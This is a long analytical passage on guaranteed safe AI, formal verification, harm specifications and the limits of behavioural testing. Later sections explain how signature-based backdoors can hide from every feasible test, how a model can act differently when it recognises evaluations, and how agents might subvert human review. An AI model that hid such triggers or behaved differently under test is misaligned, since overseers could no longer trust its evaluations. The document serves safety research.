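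The Signal project didn't fully follow this advice, because models helped write the specifications, although human experts reviewed every one. Agents also audited the finished work and selected about one percent of the codebase for people to review again. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time if the agents only make honest mistakes. But if the agents might be hostile, letting them choose what people review means trusting them again, which the kernel was meant to make unnecessary. It would be safer to select the code by a fixed rule or at random.

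The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when he and his colleagues published the framework, funds research on it through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA changed the programme's direction in November 2025 and published a new thesis in May 2026, arguing that trust concentrates in specifications and assumptions. The Signal work supports this. Concentrating trust in 26,000 reviewed lines may be a very good arrangement for software, but for actions in the wider world, one of the assumptions is that the world model is right.

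### Is there a world model to prove things about?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that an AI's outputs mostly can't be proved safe. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols match it. The AI threats that worry people most, such as an engineered disease, work through bodies and societies, which Dickson thinks are too complex to model accurately enough for a proof. Even with a good model, Dickson thinks, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic, who works on software testing, has raised similar doubts in a talk on the limits of formal verification.

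Let ε be the upper bound that the verifier has proved on the probability of harm within the model, and let δ be the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The real probability of harm is then at most ε + δ. A better verifier might reduce ε to one in a billion, but if the engineers are only 99 percent sure of their model, the limit they can claim is still about one in a hundred.

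Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, replied in 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that the critics judge the framework by a standard that was never part of it, since a guarantee can be useful without a complete model of the world. The 2024 paper supports her, because it allows probabilistic guarantees, conservative over-approximation and a distribution of world models instead of a single one. Engineers can therefore include their uncertainty in the proof.

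This answers the objection where people can limit the range of what they don't know. The engineers didn't know the tank heater's rate, but they could calculate from physics and its power rating that it couldn't exceed 3 degrees a minute. There is no such limit for a new drug. A model that fully represents our uncertainty about an untested molecule has to include the possibility that it kills the patient, so a gatekeeper that must prove the patient will survive would refuse every new drug. Using a distribution of models doesn't remove the difficulty, because the guarantee then depends on whether the distribution gives enough weight to a model close to the truth.

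Society is also hard to model because people react to the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, so a good safety record can stop predicting future safety. They use this as an argument against relying on tests alone, and say we should assume that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations. Both points count equally against a world model fitted to how people behaved in the past. But an explicit model has its assumptions written down, unlike a test record, so someone can monitor the roads and withdraw the guarantee if drivers change.

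Another comparison in the paper shows which systems suit the method. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. Bridges are a favourable case because engineers choose the materials, know the loads fairly well and can add a margin for what they don't know. Software is more favourable still, because manufacturers design a processor to behave as its manual describes, and cryptographic algorithms often have an official standard. Microsoft's engineers explain in *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* that they start from such standards when they verify their own cryptographic library. Cells and economies are less favourable, because nobody designed them to match a description.

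The method is therefore well founded for code, protocols and machines engineered to be predictable. For biology, politics and agents with open-ended tasks, there is currently no model that could support the proof, and a more capable prover would not provide one.

Developers can sometimes avoid having to model the consequences of a machine's actions by writing the specification about the actions themselves. A gatekeeper on a DNA synthesiser could provably block every sequence that isn't on an approved list, with no model of biology. People would still have to decide which sequences are safe enough to approve, without help from the proof. It is also unclear how far anyone could write "harm" itself into a specification.

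### The cost in generality and refusals

Even for software, proofs hold only under certain conditions. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a system that takes its specification from a fuzz harness, a small program that engineers already use to test a software library for crashes by feeding it many inputs. Its proofs establish that the program ends normally, without memory errors, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes and every response included in the model of the operating system. The proofs are typically about 600,000 lines long, and those lines need essentially no human review. They apply only to the calls that the harness makes, in programs that do one thing at a time on one type of processor. The guarantee doesn't extend to a program that uses the same library in a way the harness doesn't.

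Proofs can also grow faster than the programs they cover. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a verified engine that translates programs into machine code while they run. The first version had 4,400 lines of C, with 45 lines of proof per line of code. After the researchers added features to make it faster, it had 6,500 lines of C, with about 75 lines of proof per line of code. This growth matters less now that machines write the proofs, but it still gives developers a reason to keep a verified system simple and slow.

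The biggest drawback is that the gatekeeper refuses safe actions when nobody has found a proof. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) gives a rough measure of this problem. It tests whether AI agents can prove 70 properties of designs for real computer systems, many of which keep copies of data consistent across several machines. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of them at its highest effort setting. For etcd, a widely used database, it proved that there is only ever one leader among the machines, but failed to prove that confirmed entries will survive. It proved nothing about ZooKeeper, a system with a similar purpose. A gatekeeper that required these proofs would have rejected software that companies run every day.

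Provers are improving quickly, which will reduce this burden. In mid-2025, the newsletter *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* reported that the best model on Verina, a benchmark of 189 small programming tasks, completed 3.6 percent of the proofs with one attempt at each. The tasks differ too much from the Signal work to compare directly, but a year and a half before that work, nobody could have left millions of lines of proof to agents.

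Speed is a separate problem for the coding assistant, which may issue hundreds of commands an hour and can't wait weeks for a proof about each. Its developers could instead prove once that the program handling its file requests never writes outside the permitted folder. That proof would cover every later command, whatever the assistant intended, and the assistant would lose only the ability to write elsewhere. A single proof like this wouldn't work for a rule that the assistant's changes must never harm the company's customers. The gatekeeper would have to refuse nearly everything, and the company would face pressure to replace the rule with a weaker one that it could prove.

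## Can a safety specification avoid human concepts?

It is often easier to prove that an AI follows a weaker rule, because the rule uses simpler concepts. Suppose an AI decides how to distribute a hospital's backup power during a blackout. One possible safety specification is "every monitored circuit stays between 220 and 240 volts". This rule uses only concepts from physics and can be checked with a voltmeter.

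Suppose a nurse has moved a patient into a side room whose circuit isn't on the list. The AI cuts off the side room to keep the voltage up elsewhere, and the patient's ventilator stops. The system has still met its specification. The engineers could add the side room to the list, but the same thing could then happen to an oxygen pump in a corridor. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy like this may track harm well in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the proxy. An AI that searches hard for ways to keep up the voltage on listed circuits will find that the easiest way is to cut power to unlisted ones.

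The specification "No patient is harmed" covers the ventilator wherever it is. But a verifier can't use that sentence until someone has formally defined a patient, harm, what counts as the AI causing harm, and the baseline for judging a patient worse off. Even with "patient", it is unclear whether the word includes a visitor who faints in the corridor.

### A formal definition of harm

The philosopher Ben Bradley called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) try to define harm instead, because automated systems lack the informal understanding that people rely on.

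They use a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how some depend on others. To find out what would have happened under a different action, one changes the action's value and recalculates. One variable stands for the outcome for the person concerned. A utility function u scores each outcome from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and a default utility d sets the level below which an outcome can count as harmful. An action x that leads to outcome o harms the person if there are an alternative action x′ and an outcome o′ that meet two conditions:

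- **H1:** u(o) < d.
- **H2:** Doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

Strict harm also requires that the alternative would not have turned out even worse:

- **H3:** u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that x′ would in fact have produced.

Suppose the loss of power leaves the patient with brain damage (a utility of 0.2), and she would otherwise have had an uneventful night (a utility of 0.9). If d is also 0.9, cutting off the side room meets all three conditions.

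H2 uses a subtler test of causation than whether the outcome would have been different without the action. Suppose the ventilator also had a worn motor that would have failed a minute later, so the patient would have suffered the same damage anyway. Under the simple test, the AI did not cause the damage. Beckers and colleagues allow some facts to be held fixed as they actually were. The motor never stopped the ventilator, because the power went first. With that fact held fixed, the patient would have been fine if the AI had left the power on, so the AI caused the damage. Otherwise, the specification would let the AI cut off anyone who was about to suffer the same harm from another cause.

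Changing only the default can change whether an action counts as harm. Beckers and colleagues compare a customer who leaves no tip in the United States with one who leaves no tip in a European country where nobody expects one. The actions, causes and utilities can be identical in both cases. The customer harms the waiter if the default is that he gets a tip, but merely fails to benefit him if the default is that he doesn't.

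In the hospital, the default can determine whether any plan is acceptable. Suppose the generator can power only one of two ventilators. If the default for each patient is normal care, either choice harms someone. Doing nothing harms both, so the gatekeeper has no safe fallback. During a shortage, the engineers might lower the default to the utility of a patient who gets no power. Neither choice then counts as harm, but neither does cutting off both patients for no reason. To get a sensible result, the engineers need a rule about who has priority, and the definition doesn't include one.

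Whether an action counts as harm also depends on which actions the model includes. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a fence, injuring its driver, to avoid a worse collision. The car did not strictly harm him if its only alternative was to do nothing, but it did if it could have alerted him and he would then have avoided both crashes.

*Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same three researchers, defines a measure of harm. When x caused the outcome, the harm is the largest value of min(d, u(o′)) − u(o) over the alternatives, or zero if that is negative. For the patient in the side room, it is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A controller could use such numbers to choose to darken a corridor rather than stop a ventilator. They don't determine how to combine harms to different people, and Beckers and colleagues argue that adding them up, weighted by probability, is not always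 appropriate.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, instead use a default action, which for the hospital might be the standard emergency procedure. Beckers and colleagues object that this makes the default action harmless by definition, although a doctor who follows the guidelines can still harm a patient with a rare allergy. Richens and colleagues object in turn that an action can bring someone below the default utility without being what we would call harmful.

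Beckers and colleagues consider it an advantage that people can disagree about the default, because the definition shows exactly where they differ. That would help a court, but a verifier can't start without a value for the default. The definition still requires no assumption about how the AI thinks, because it concerns only the effects of an action.

### Finding the patient in the model

To evaluate H1 for the patient, the verifier needs a world model with a variable for her condition. Engineers can include one if they write the model themselves. But Dalrymple and colleagues expect that where people are involved, developers may have to learn the model from data instead.

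A model's ontology is the set of objects and properties it uses to describe the world. A learned model of a hospital might predict every sensor reading from ten thousand numbers, none of which stands for a person. Ontology identification is the problem of finding what a human term, such as "person", refers to in a model that uses different categories.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, an early treatment of the problem, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that replaces its model of the world with a better one. The agent's goal is a utility function U defined on the states of the old model, so it may have no meaning in the new one. De Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones, so that the agent can score a new state s as U(φ(s)). The map may assign a new state to several old ones with different probabilities. He chooses φ together with a map from old states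 to new ones, so that each model can predict the other's behaviour as accurately as possible.

His example is an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four places, and it can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five places. A simple search found a map that matches each end with its counterpart and splits the new middle place about equally between the two old middle places. The goal is unchanged after translation, since the right end still scores 1 and everywhere else scores 0.

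That goal was easy to translate because the agent can sense when it has reached the right end. If it had wanted to stand in the third of the four places, the same map would give the new fourth place a score of 1 and the middle place about 0.5. The 0.5 is a by-product of fitting one model to the other; nobody decided that the middle place was half as good. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

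Later work uses the goal of making as much diamond as possible, which sounds perfectly clear. Diamond consists of carbon atoms each bonded to four others. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* separates two difficulties. We may not know what carbon atoms are ultimately made of, and even if we do, we may not know how to find diamonds in the agent's model. *Ontology identification*, a version of the article on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei and build an agent that can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. When the agent finds evidence of nuclear physics, its simplest explanation is that a giant computer made of such atoms is simulating nuclear physics, so it tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer.

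The obvious fix is to redefine carbon as any nucleus with six protons. That definition includes carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons and which the old definition never had to deal with. The article compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, once we know that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. Similarly, in the hospital, a brain-dead organ donor on a ventilator may produce many of the same sensor readings as a patient in a coma. If engineers define "patient" as a pattern in those readings, they have decided whether the donor counts as one, perhaps without noticing.

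### Three ways to leave out human values

Safety would be much simpler to specify without mentioning anyone's welfare. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss conservative specifications, which are stricter than safety requires. For example, one might require that the AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. That would be useless for a system whose job is to switch circuits on and off. Impact measures, a more flexible version, penalise an AI for changing the world more than it needs to.

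One of the best known is attainable utility preservation, developed by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It measures how much an action changes the AI's ability to pursue goals other than its own. In state s, the AI scores an action a by

R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

R(s, a) is the reward for the AI's real task. There are n auxiliary goals, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the AI could expect for goal i if it took action a and then pursued only that goal. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The auxiliary goals can be random, which makes the measure look free of human values.

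Suppose the auxiliary goals are to keep the fuel tank full and the lights on, and the generator must start now, before its starter battery dies. If the AI does nothing, it could get 10 units of reward for fuel and none for light. If it starts the generator, it could get 9 for fuel and 8 for light. Starting the generator therefore incurs a penalty of λ(1 + 8)/2 = 4.5λ, even though the patients badly need it. Cutting off the side room may incur no penalty, because the death of the patient there makes no difference to the fuel or the lights. Random goals about every detail of the hospital would include her, but might give her no more weight than a broken cup. To protect her in particular, someone has to choose goals that depend on her or adjust the measure in some other way.

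Someone also has to choose the baseline. The formula compares an action with one step of inaction from the present state. If the baseline were instead the state at the start of the blackout, the AI would have a reason to prevent changes that people make, such as moving patients out. If it were a world in which the AI had never acted, saving a patient would create a lasting difference from the baseline, and the AI would have a reason to undo the rescue.

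Andrew Critch has explored a different proposal, which is to protect the boundaries between agents and their surroundings, such as a cell's membrane or a person's skin. In one formal version, a boundary B separates an interior I from an environment E if P(I, E | B) = P(I | B) P(E | B). Once you know the state of the boundary, the environment gives you no further information about the interior. A specification could forbid the AI from affecting an interior except through channels that the agent inside controls, without mentioning what the agent wants.

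Switching off a patient's ventilator doesn't break her skin, so a rule that protects people's boundaries covers it only if the ventilator counts as inside her boundary. The reason to count it is that it does the work of her lungs. Bacteria and tumours also have boundaries, so a rule that protected every boundary would forbid antibiotics and cancer treatment. Engineers would have to decide whose boundaries matter, and would need an account of consent to allow surgery.

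*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 thesis for ARIA's programme, gives another example of a specification, an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. One way to write it is P(H | a) − P(H | ∅) ≤ ε, where H is the harmful outcome, a is the AI's action, ∅ is doing nothing and ε is the bound. This specification still uses the concept of harm, but it doesn't have to say how well off patients ought to be.

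Suppose the AI's plan has a 5 percent chance of killing a patient, and ε is 1 percent. If doing nothing means leaving the generator off, the chance of a death might be 90 percent, so the plan passes, as would one with an 80 percent chance of killing someone. If doing nothing means leaving the controls to the engineer on duty, whose chance of losing a patient is 1 percent, the AI's plan adds 4 percentage points of risk, more than ε allows, and fails. People therefore have to choose what counts as doing nothing, as well as H and ε. Ammann acknowledges that specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk and wants the people affected to deliberate about them.

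### Are human concepts good enough?

Even if people make all these judgements carefully, their concepts might be inadequate. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that human concepts may be too limited to guide an AI far more intelligent than us, because it would have options we could not have imagined. Nobody can give an example of such an option, so he imagines that ants have somehow got humans to do what the ants want, and he writes seven short memoirs by these humans. He assumes that the control works as intended and asks whether the ants should be pleased with the result.

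In one memoir, humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters, but never study the world, so they are helpless when a disease strikes. In another, they have more freedom and get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on farms and release them beside the colonies to hunt. Some of the anteaters eat ants before the humans kill them. The ants couldn't have forbidden this because they have no concept of an anteater farm. In a later memoir, humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In the last, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since such ants would no longer be the same kind of creature.

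A cautious developer might accept losing the antifungal, which is like a gatekeeper refusing safe actions. The anteater farms are more worrying, but an ant could object to dead ants without knowing what a farm is. Similarly, the rule "no patient dies for lack of power" covers ways of killing a patient that no engineer has imagined, as long as the world model predicts the death. Conitzer's argument is therefore strongest against lists of forbidden actions, and against the hope that we could direct a vastly superior intelligence and still get most of the benefit. It is weaker against a narrow limit on a familiar outcome. He also acknowledges that alignment researchers may have more modest systems in mind, such as an AI that surpasses people in only some respects.

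### When a translation can be trusted

A limit on deaths still requires a model in which someone can identify deaths. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out when a variable in one model is guaranteed to be translatable from another model's variables. Suppose an engineer and a learned model make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Suppose also that both hidden variables satisfy mediation, meaning that each accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so the two sets are independent once its value is known. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the engineer's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the model's, whatever hidden variable the model uses, only if the engineer's variable also satisfies redundancy, meaning that it can be determined from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

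The model might use either set of observations, X₁ or X₂, as its hidden variable, since each satisfies mediation. The engineer's variable is a function of the model's variable in both cases only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it. Conversely, if each set does determine it, the model's variable must contain that information, because it connects the two sets.

The temperature of a gas is a good example of a concept that is guaranteed to translate between models that make the same predictions. If the gas is in equilibrium, one can read the temperature from any large enough part of it, and the parts are otherwise independent. Whether a hospital has mains power comes close to meeting these conditions, because one can tell from the equipment in any ward. Harm to a patient doesn't, because neither the ventilator's readings nor the nurse's notes are enough on their own to establish it. It may still be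 possible to translate "harm", but this isn't guaranteed to work for every model. Wentworth and Lorell point to a lot of evidence that humans and neural networks converge on similar concepts in practice. But their theorem applies only when both sides make the same predictions, and a model that predicts much better than we do would not meet that condition.

Even a model that has learned the right variables may have mixed them together. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) studies a method of learning a model from raw observations and concludes that it can at best learn h(z) = Qz, where z is the list of true variables, h(z) is the model's version of them and Q is a transformation such as a rotation. Let v be the voltage on a circuit and w a patient's oxygen level, both on a standard scale. The model might contain p = (v + w)/√2 and q = (v − w)/√2 instead of v and w. It would predict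 just as well, but a rule that keeps p above some limit would allow dangerously low oxygen whenever the voltage was high. Engineers need to know that w = (p − q)/√2, and they need some oxygen measurements to discover this.

The data must also cover the actions that matter. Under the assumptions of *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026), the training data determine the effect of every action in every state if the recorded actions vary enough in each state. A hospital's records are unlikely to meet this condition, because doctors don't withdraw intensive care as an experiment.

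Only people can label examples of harm, and they label what they believe happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and people watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it. A translation from an AI's features into human concepts would, if trained on such labels, learn what looks like a grasp. Lang and Forré therefore represent separately how far a feature is present and how far a person believes it is. In their theory, if a model's features translate linearly into the person's in a way that fits those beliefs, researchers may be able to recover what the person values from the mistaken feedback. They admit that nobody has an explicit list of the features people use.

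The specifications that Dalrymple and colleagues consider include some written in logic, with neural networks trained to recognise human concepts as the basic terms. A proof that an AI meets such a specification would still be valid if the network for "patient" failed to recognise a patient, but the specification would not protect that person.

If people write the world model, they define variables such as "patient" themselves. They may leave out something relevant, such as a side room, but they don't have to assume anything about the AI. If the world model is learned, the safety proof also relies on a translation between the model's categories and human ones. Trusting that translation without checking it assumes that the world model's categories resemble ours.

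## How much can behavioural tests prove?

Engineers who don't trust a translation of an AI's categories into human terms can test its behaviour instead. Behavioural testing doesn't depend on how the system works inside, so a count of failures means the same thing whether the system is a neural network, a lookup table or a person. But testers can try only some of the inputs, and they have to use statistics to infer how the system will behave on the rest.

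### What a clean record shows

Suppose the coding assistant has an unknown probability p of writing outside its permitted folder on a randomly chosen request. If testers run n independent requests, the probability that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean record unlikely, so a clean record is evidence against high rates. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The largest p that remains is given by

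(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.0003. An assistant that failed at that rate would fail about 300,000 times in a billion uses. The true rate might be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't establish that. To get the limit down to one in a billion, testers would need about three billion clean tests.

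The calculation assumes nothing about how the assistant thinks, but it does assume that testers draw their inputs from the deployment distribution, that they recognise every failure, and that the assistant behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it.

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered an aircraft standard that allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this standard would fail on average about once every 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

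Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could fix bugs as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that science can justify only relatively modest claims about how reliable software is.

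Testing is more practical for a system that receives inputs rarely in use but runs quickly in testing. Language models have some of this advantage, since a developer can run many copies at once. If each of the coding assistant's tasks takes ten minutes, 100,000 copies could finish three billion tests in about seven months. Someone would still have to judge the results, and the developer would have to repeat the tests whenever the model changed.

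### When a clean record is strong evidence

Numbers like these have led some critics to dismiss safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test inputs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, replies that benchmarks are informative about common harms and nearly useless for rare ones, and that one can calculate where the boundary lies. (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.)

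The calculation compares two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p and that it is half of p. A clean run of n tests multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 harmful requests. A clean run on all of them multiplies the odds by 0.07 if p is 1 percent, but by 0.77, which is hardly any change, if p is 0.1 percent. The table shows how many clean tests Kaur finds are needed for three kinds of claim.

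| Claim | p = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of the higher rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| The odds of the higher rate fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| A model with harm rate p would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

The largest of the paper's eight test suites has 2,100 items, which is plenty for the first column but far too few for the last two. If 100,000 tests is the practical maximum, a clean run can't halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur recommends that the field rely on other evidence for such harms instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

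The paper claims that when the harm rate is 1 percent, a clean run on AdvBench is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. This is true but less surprising than it sounds. A model with a 1 percent harm rate should fail about five times in AdvBench's 520 tests, so a single failure also favours a lower rate. For a catastrophic harm, the more important difference is that one reproducible failure proves the model can cause it, whereas a clean run can't rule that out.

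Skilled attackers can learn more from fewer attempts. Suppose a red team's full campaign would break 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same when p is 0.1 percent. But the team has to know the 90 percent figure, and measuring it requires a reference model that definitely has the dangerous ability. The team must then assume that the new model resembles the reference model closely enough for the same attacks to work on both. That assumption could fail for a new kind of system, just as a comparison with people could.

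### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to learn more from each test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that it refuses once might succeed on the thousandth attempt. They therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the bad behaviour, rather than recording a pass or a failure. They then examine how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

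Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests a form for this growth. Let p be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches, and let ψ = −ln(−ln p). The method assumes that, for large n, ln(1/n) = aψ + b. It estimates a and b from the ten riskiest test queries, then uses the fitted line to predict p for a much larger n.

Suppose one query in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing instructions for a poison, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from 6 to 4. If this pattern holds, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. A deployment with 100,000 queries should then include one with about a 1.7 percent chance of producing the instructions, far higher than the chance for any test query.

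Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They usually measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes much less computation than sampling many answers. They used between 100 and 1,000 test queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, and it was too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test queries instead of only the riskiest ones, was too low 72 percent of the time. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

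Across all settings, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, so some of the misses were very large. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the forecasts were right 75 percent of the time about whether at least one query would succeed on more than half of attempts. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model's answers may not match what it would do.

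The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked, because that would mean running billions of queries. The forecast also assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the ten riskiest test queries are already on the straight part of the curve. If a failure had a separate cause and no test query came close to triggering it, there would be no trend to extrapolate.

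### When testing doesn't match use

Tests and real use can differ for ordinary reasons. Suppose the coding assistant always damages files written in an old payroll language, and one request in 100,000 involves such a file. A run of 10,000 tests has about a 90 percent chance of including no such files. The company then buys a firm that still uses the language, and now a tenth of requests involve these files. The tests were a fair sample of requests when the company ran them, but the failure rate has since risen ten-thousandfold without any change in the assistant.

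If engineers knew that no input would ever be more than c times as common in use as in testing, they could allow for the change by multiplying the upper limit on the failure rate by c. But an attacker looks for inputs that make the system fail and sends them every time, so c would have to be too large for the limit to be useful.

Benchmarks may not resemble ordinary use from the start. Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmarks might be closer to real attacks, but no large public collection of those exists for comparison.

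Test prompts are also often variations on shared templates, so they aren't independent. If each template produces 25 prompts and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, then 10,000 tests provide only as much information as about 2,900 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.0003 to about 0.001.

Scoring is another source of error. If the scorer detects only half of all failures, the limit the tests set on the failure rate doubles. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, the tests set no limit on that kind. Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure, and they may not anticipate strange ones.

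Even a simple count can be ambiguous. Kaur discusses Anthropic's report that four of 328 test prompts led Claude 2 to give a response worse than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, so the figure counts the prompts that can produce such a response. Users want to know how many responses are harmful, but they can't work that out from the published numbers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) raises the broader question of when an attack success rate counts as a measurement of safety, and notes that Anthropic has described red-teaming as a qualitative approach that can come before a quantitative one.

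### A backdoor that no test can find

A system can also behave differently in tests than in use because someone designed it to. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can be done in a way no feasible test would reveal. In its hypothetical example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company secretly wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits.

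It can do this with a digital signature, a cryptographic method for proving who wrote a message. The author has a secret key that produces a signature for any message. A matching public key lets anyone check a signature but doesn't help them forge one. The company adds a check to the loan program that treats part of each application as a message and some of the digits as a possible signature. If the signature is invalid, as it will be for practically every honest application, the program gives its normal answer. If it is valid, the program gives whatever answer the company wants.

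The bank would have to forge a signature to find an input on which this program differs from the honest one. If one string of digits in 2¹²⁸ is a valid signature, three billion random tests would have about one chance in 10²⁹ of finding one. A cleverer search wouldn't help, as long as the signature scheme is secure. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it.

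The backdoor is consistent with the zero-failure bound. If future applications come from the distribution that the bank tested, they will almost never trigger the backdoor. The danger comes from someone with the key, who can send inputs that would almost never occur in that distribution.

In this version, an auditor who read the program might see the signature check, even though she couldn't trigger it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result for certain simple networks whose training begins by choosing random features. The company can replace the random numbers with ones that only look random. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient procedure can then tell the network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and training data.

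These theorems prove that a program can behave well on every feasible test and still have a harmful hidden function. They assume a malicious trainer, so they don't show that ordinary training produces backdoors, and the stronger result doesn't cover large language models. One partial defence is to add random noise to each input and average the program's answers, which makes small changes to the input harmless without anyone having to find the backdoor. It fails if the attacker can make larger changes than the defender allowed for.

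### Behaviour that depends on the test

A system can also respond to signs that it is being tested even if no one has planted a backdoor. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, although it needn't involve awareness in the ordinary sense. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a system as evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any variable correlated with the test setting, such as how tidy the prompts are. This dependence might serve a goal of the system's or be an accident of training, and the test results would look the same either way.

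Suppose the coding assistant asks before deleting files in small projects but not in large ones, and all the test projects are small. Then 10,000 clean tests put an upper limit on its failure rate in small projects but provide no evidence about large ones. This is true whether or not the assistant has a concept of a test.

Other researchers use "evaluation awareness" for the ability to tell tests from real use, which is easier to measure. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from, choosing the questions that worked best for that model. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so guessing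 would score 0.5. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

These scores depend partly on the method. Questions chosen for one model could lower another's score by as much as 0.08, and transcripts written by Claude models looked more like real use to every judge. The scores also measure how well models can recognise tests when asked. Li and colleagues did not measure whether models notice tests unprompted or act differently when they do.

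Developers sometimes count how often a model writes that it is in a test. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that this rate rose from 20 to 80 percent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, another language model, mentioned testing about as often in real use as in its developers' safety tests, except in tests of attempts to get around its safeguards.

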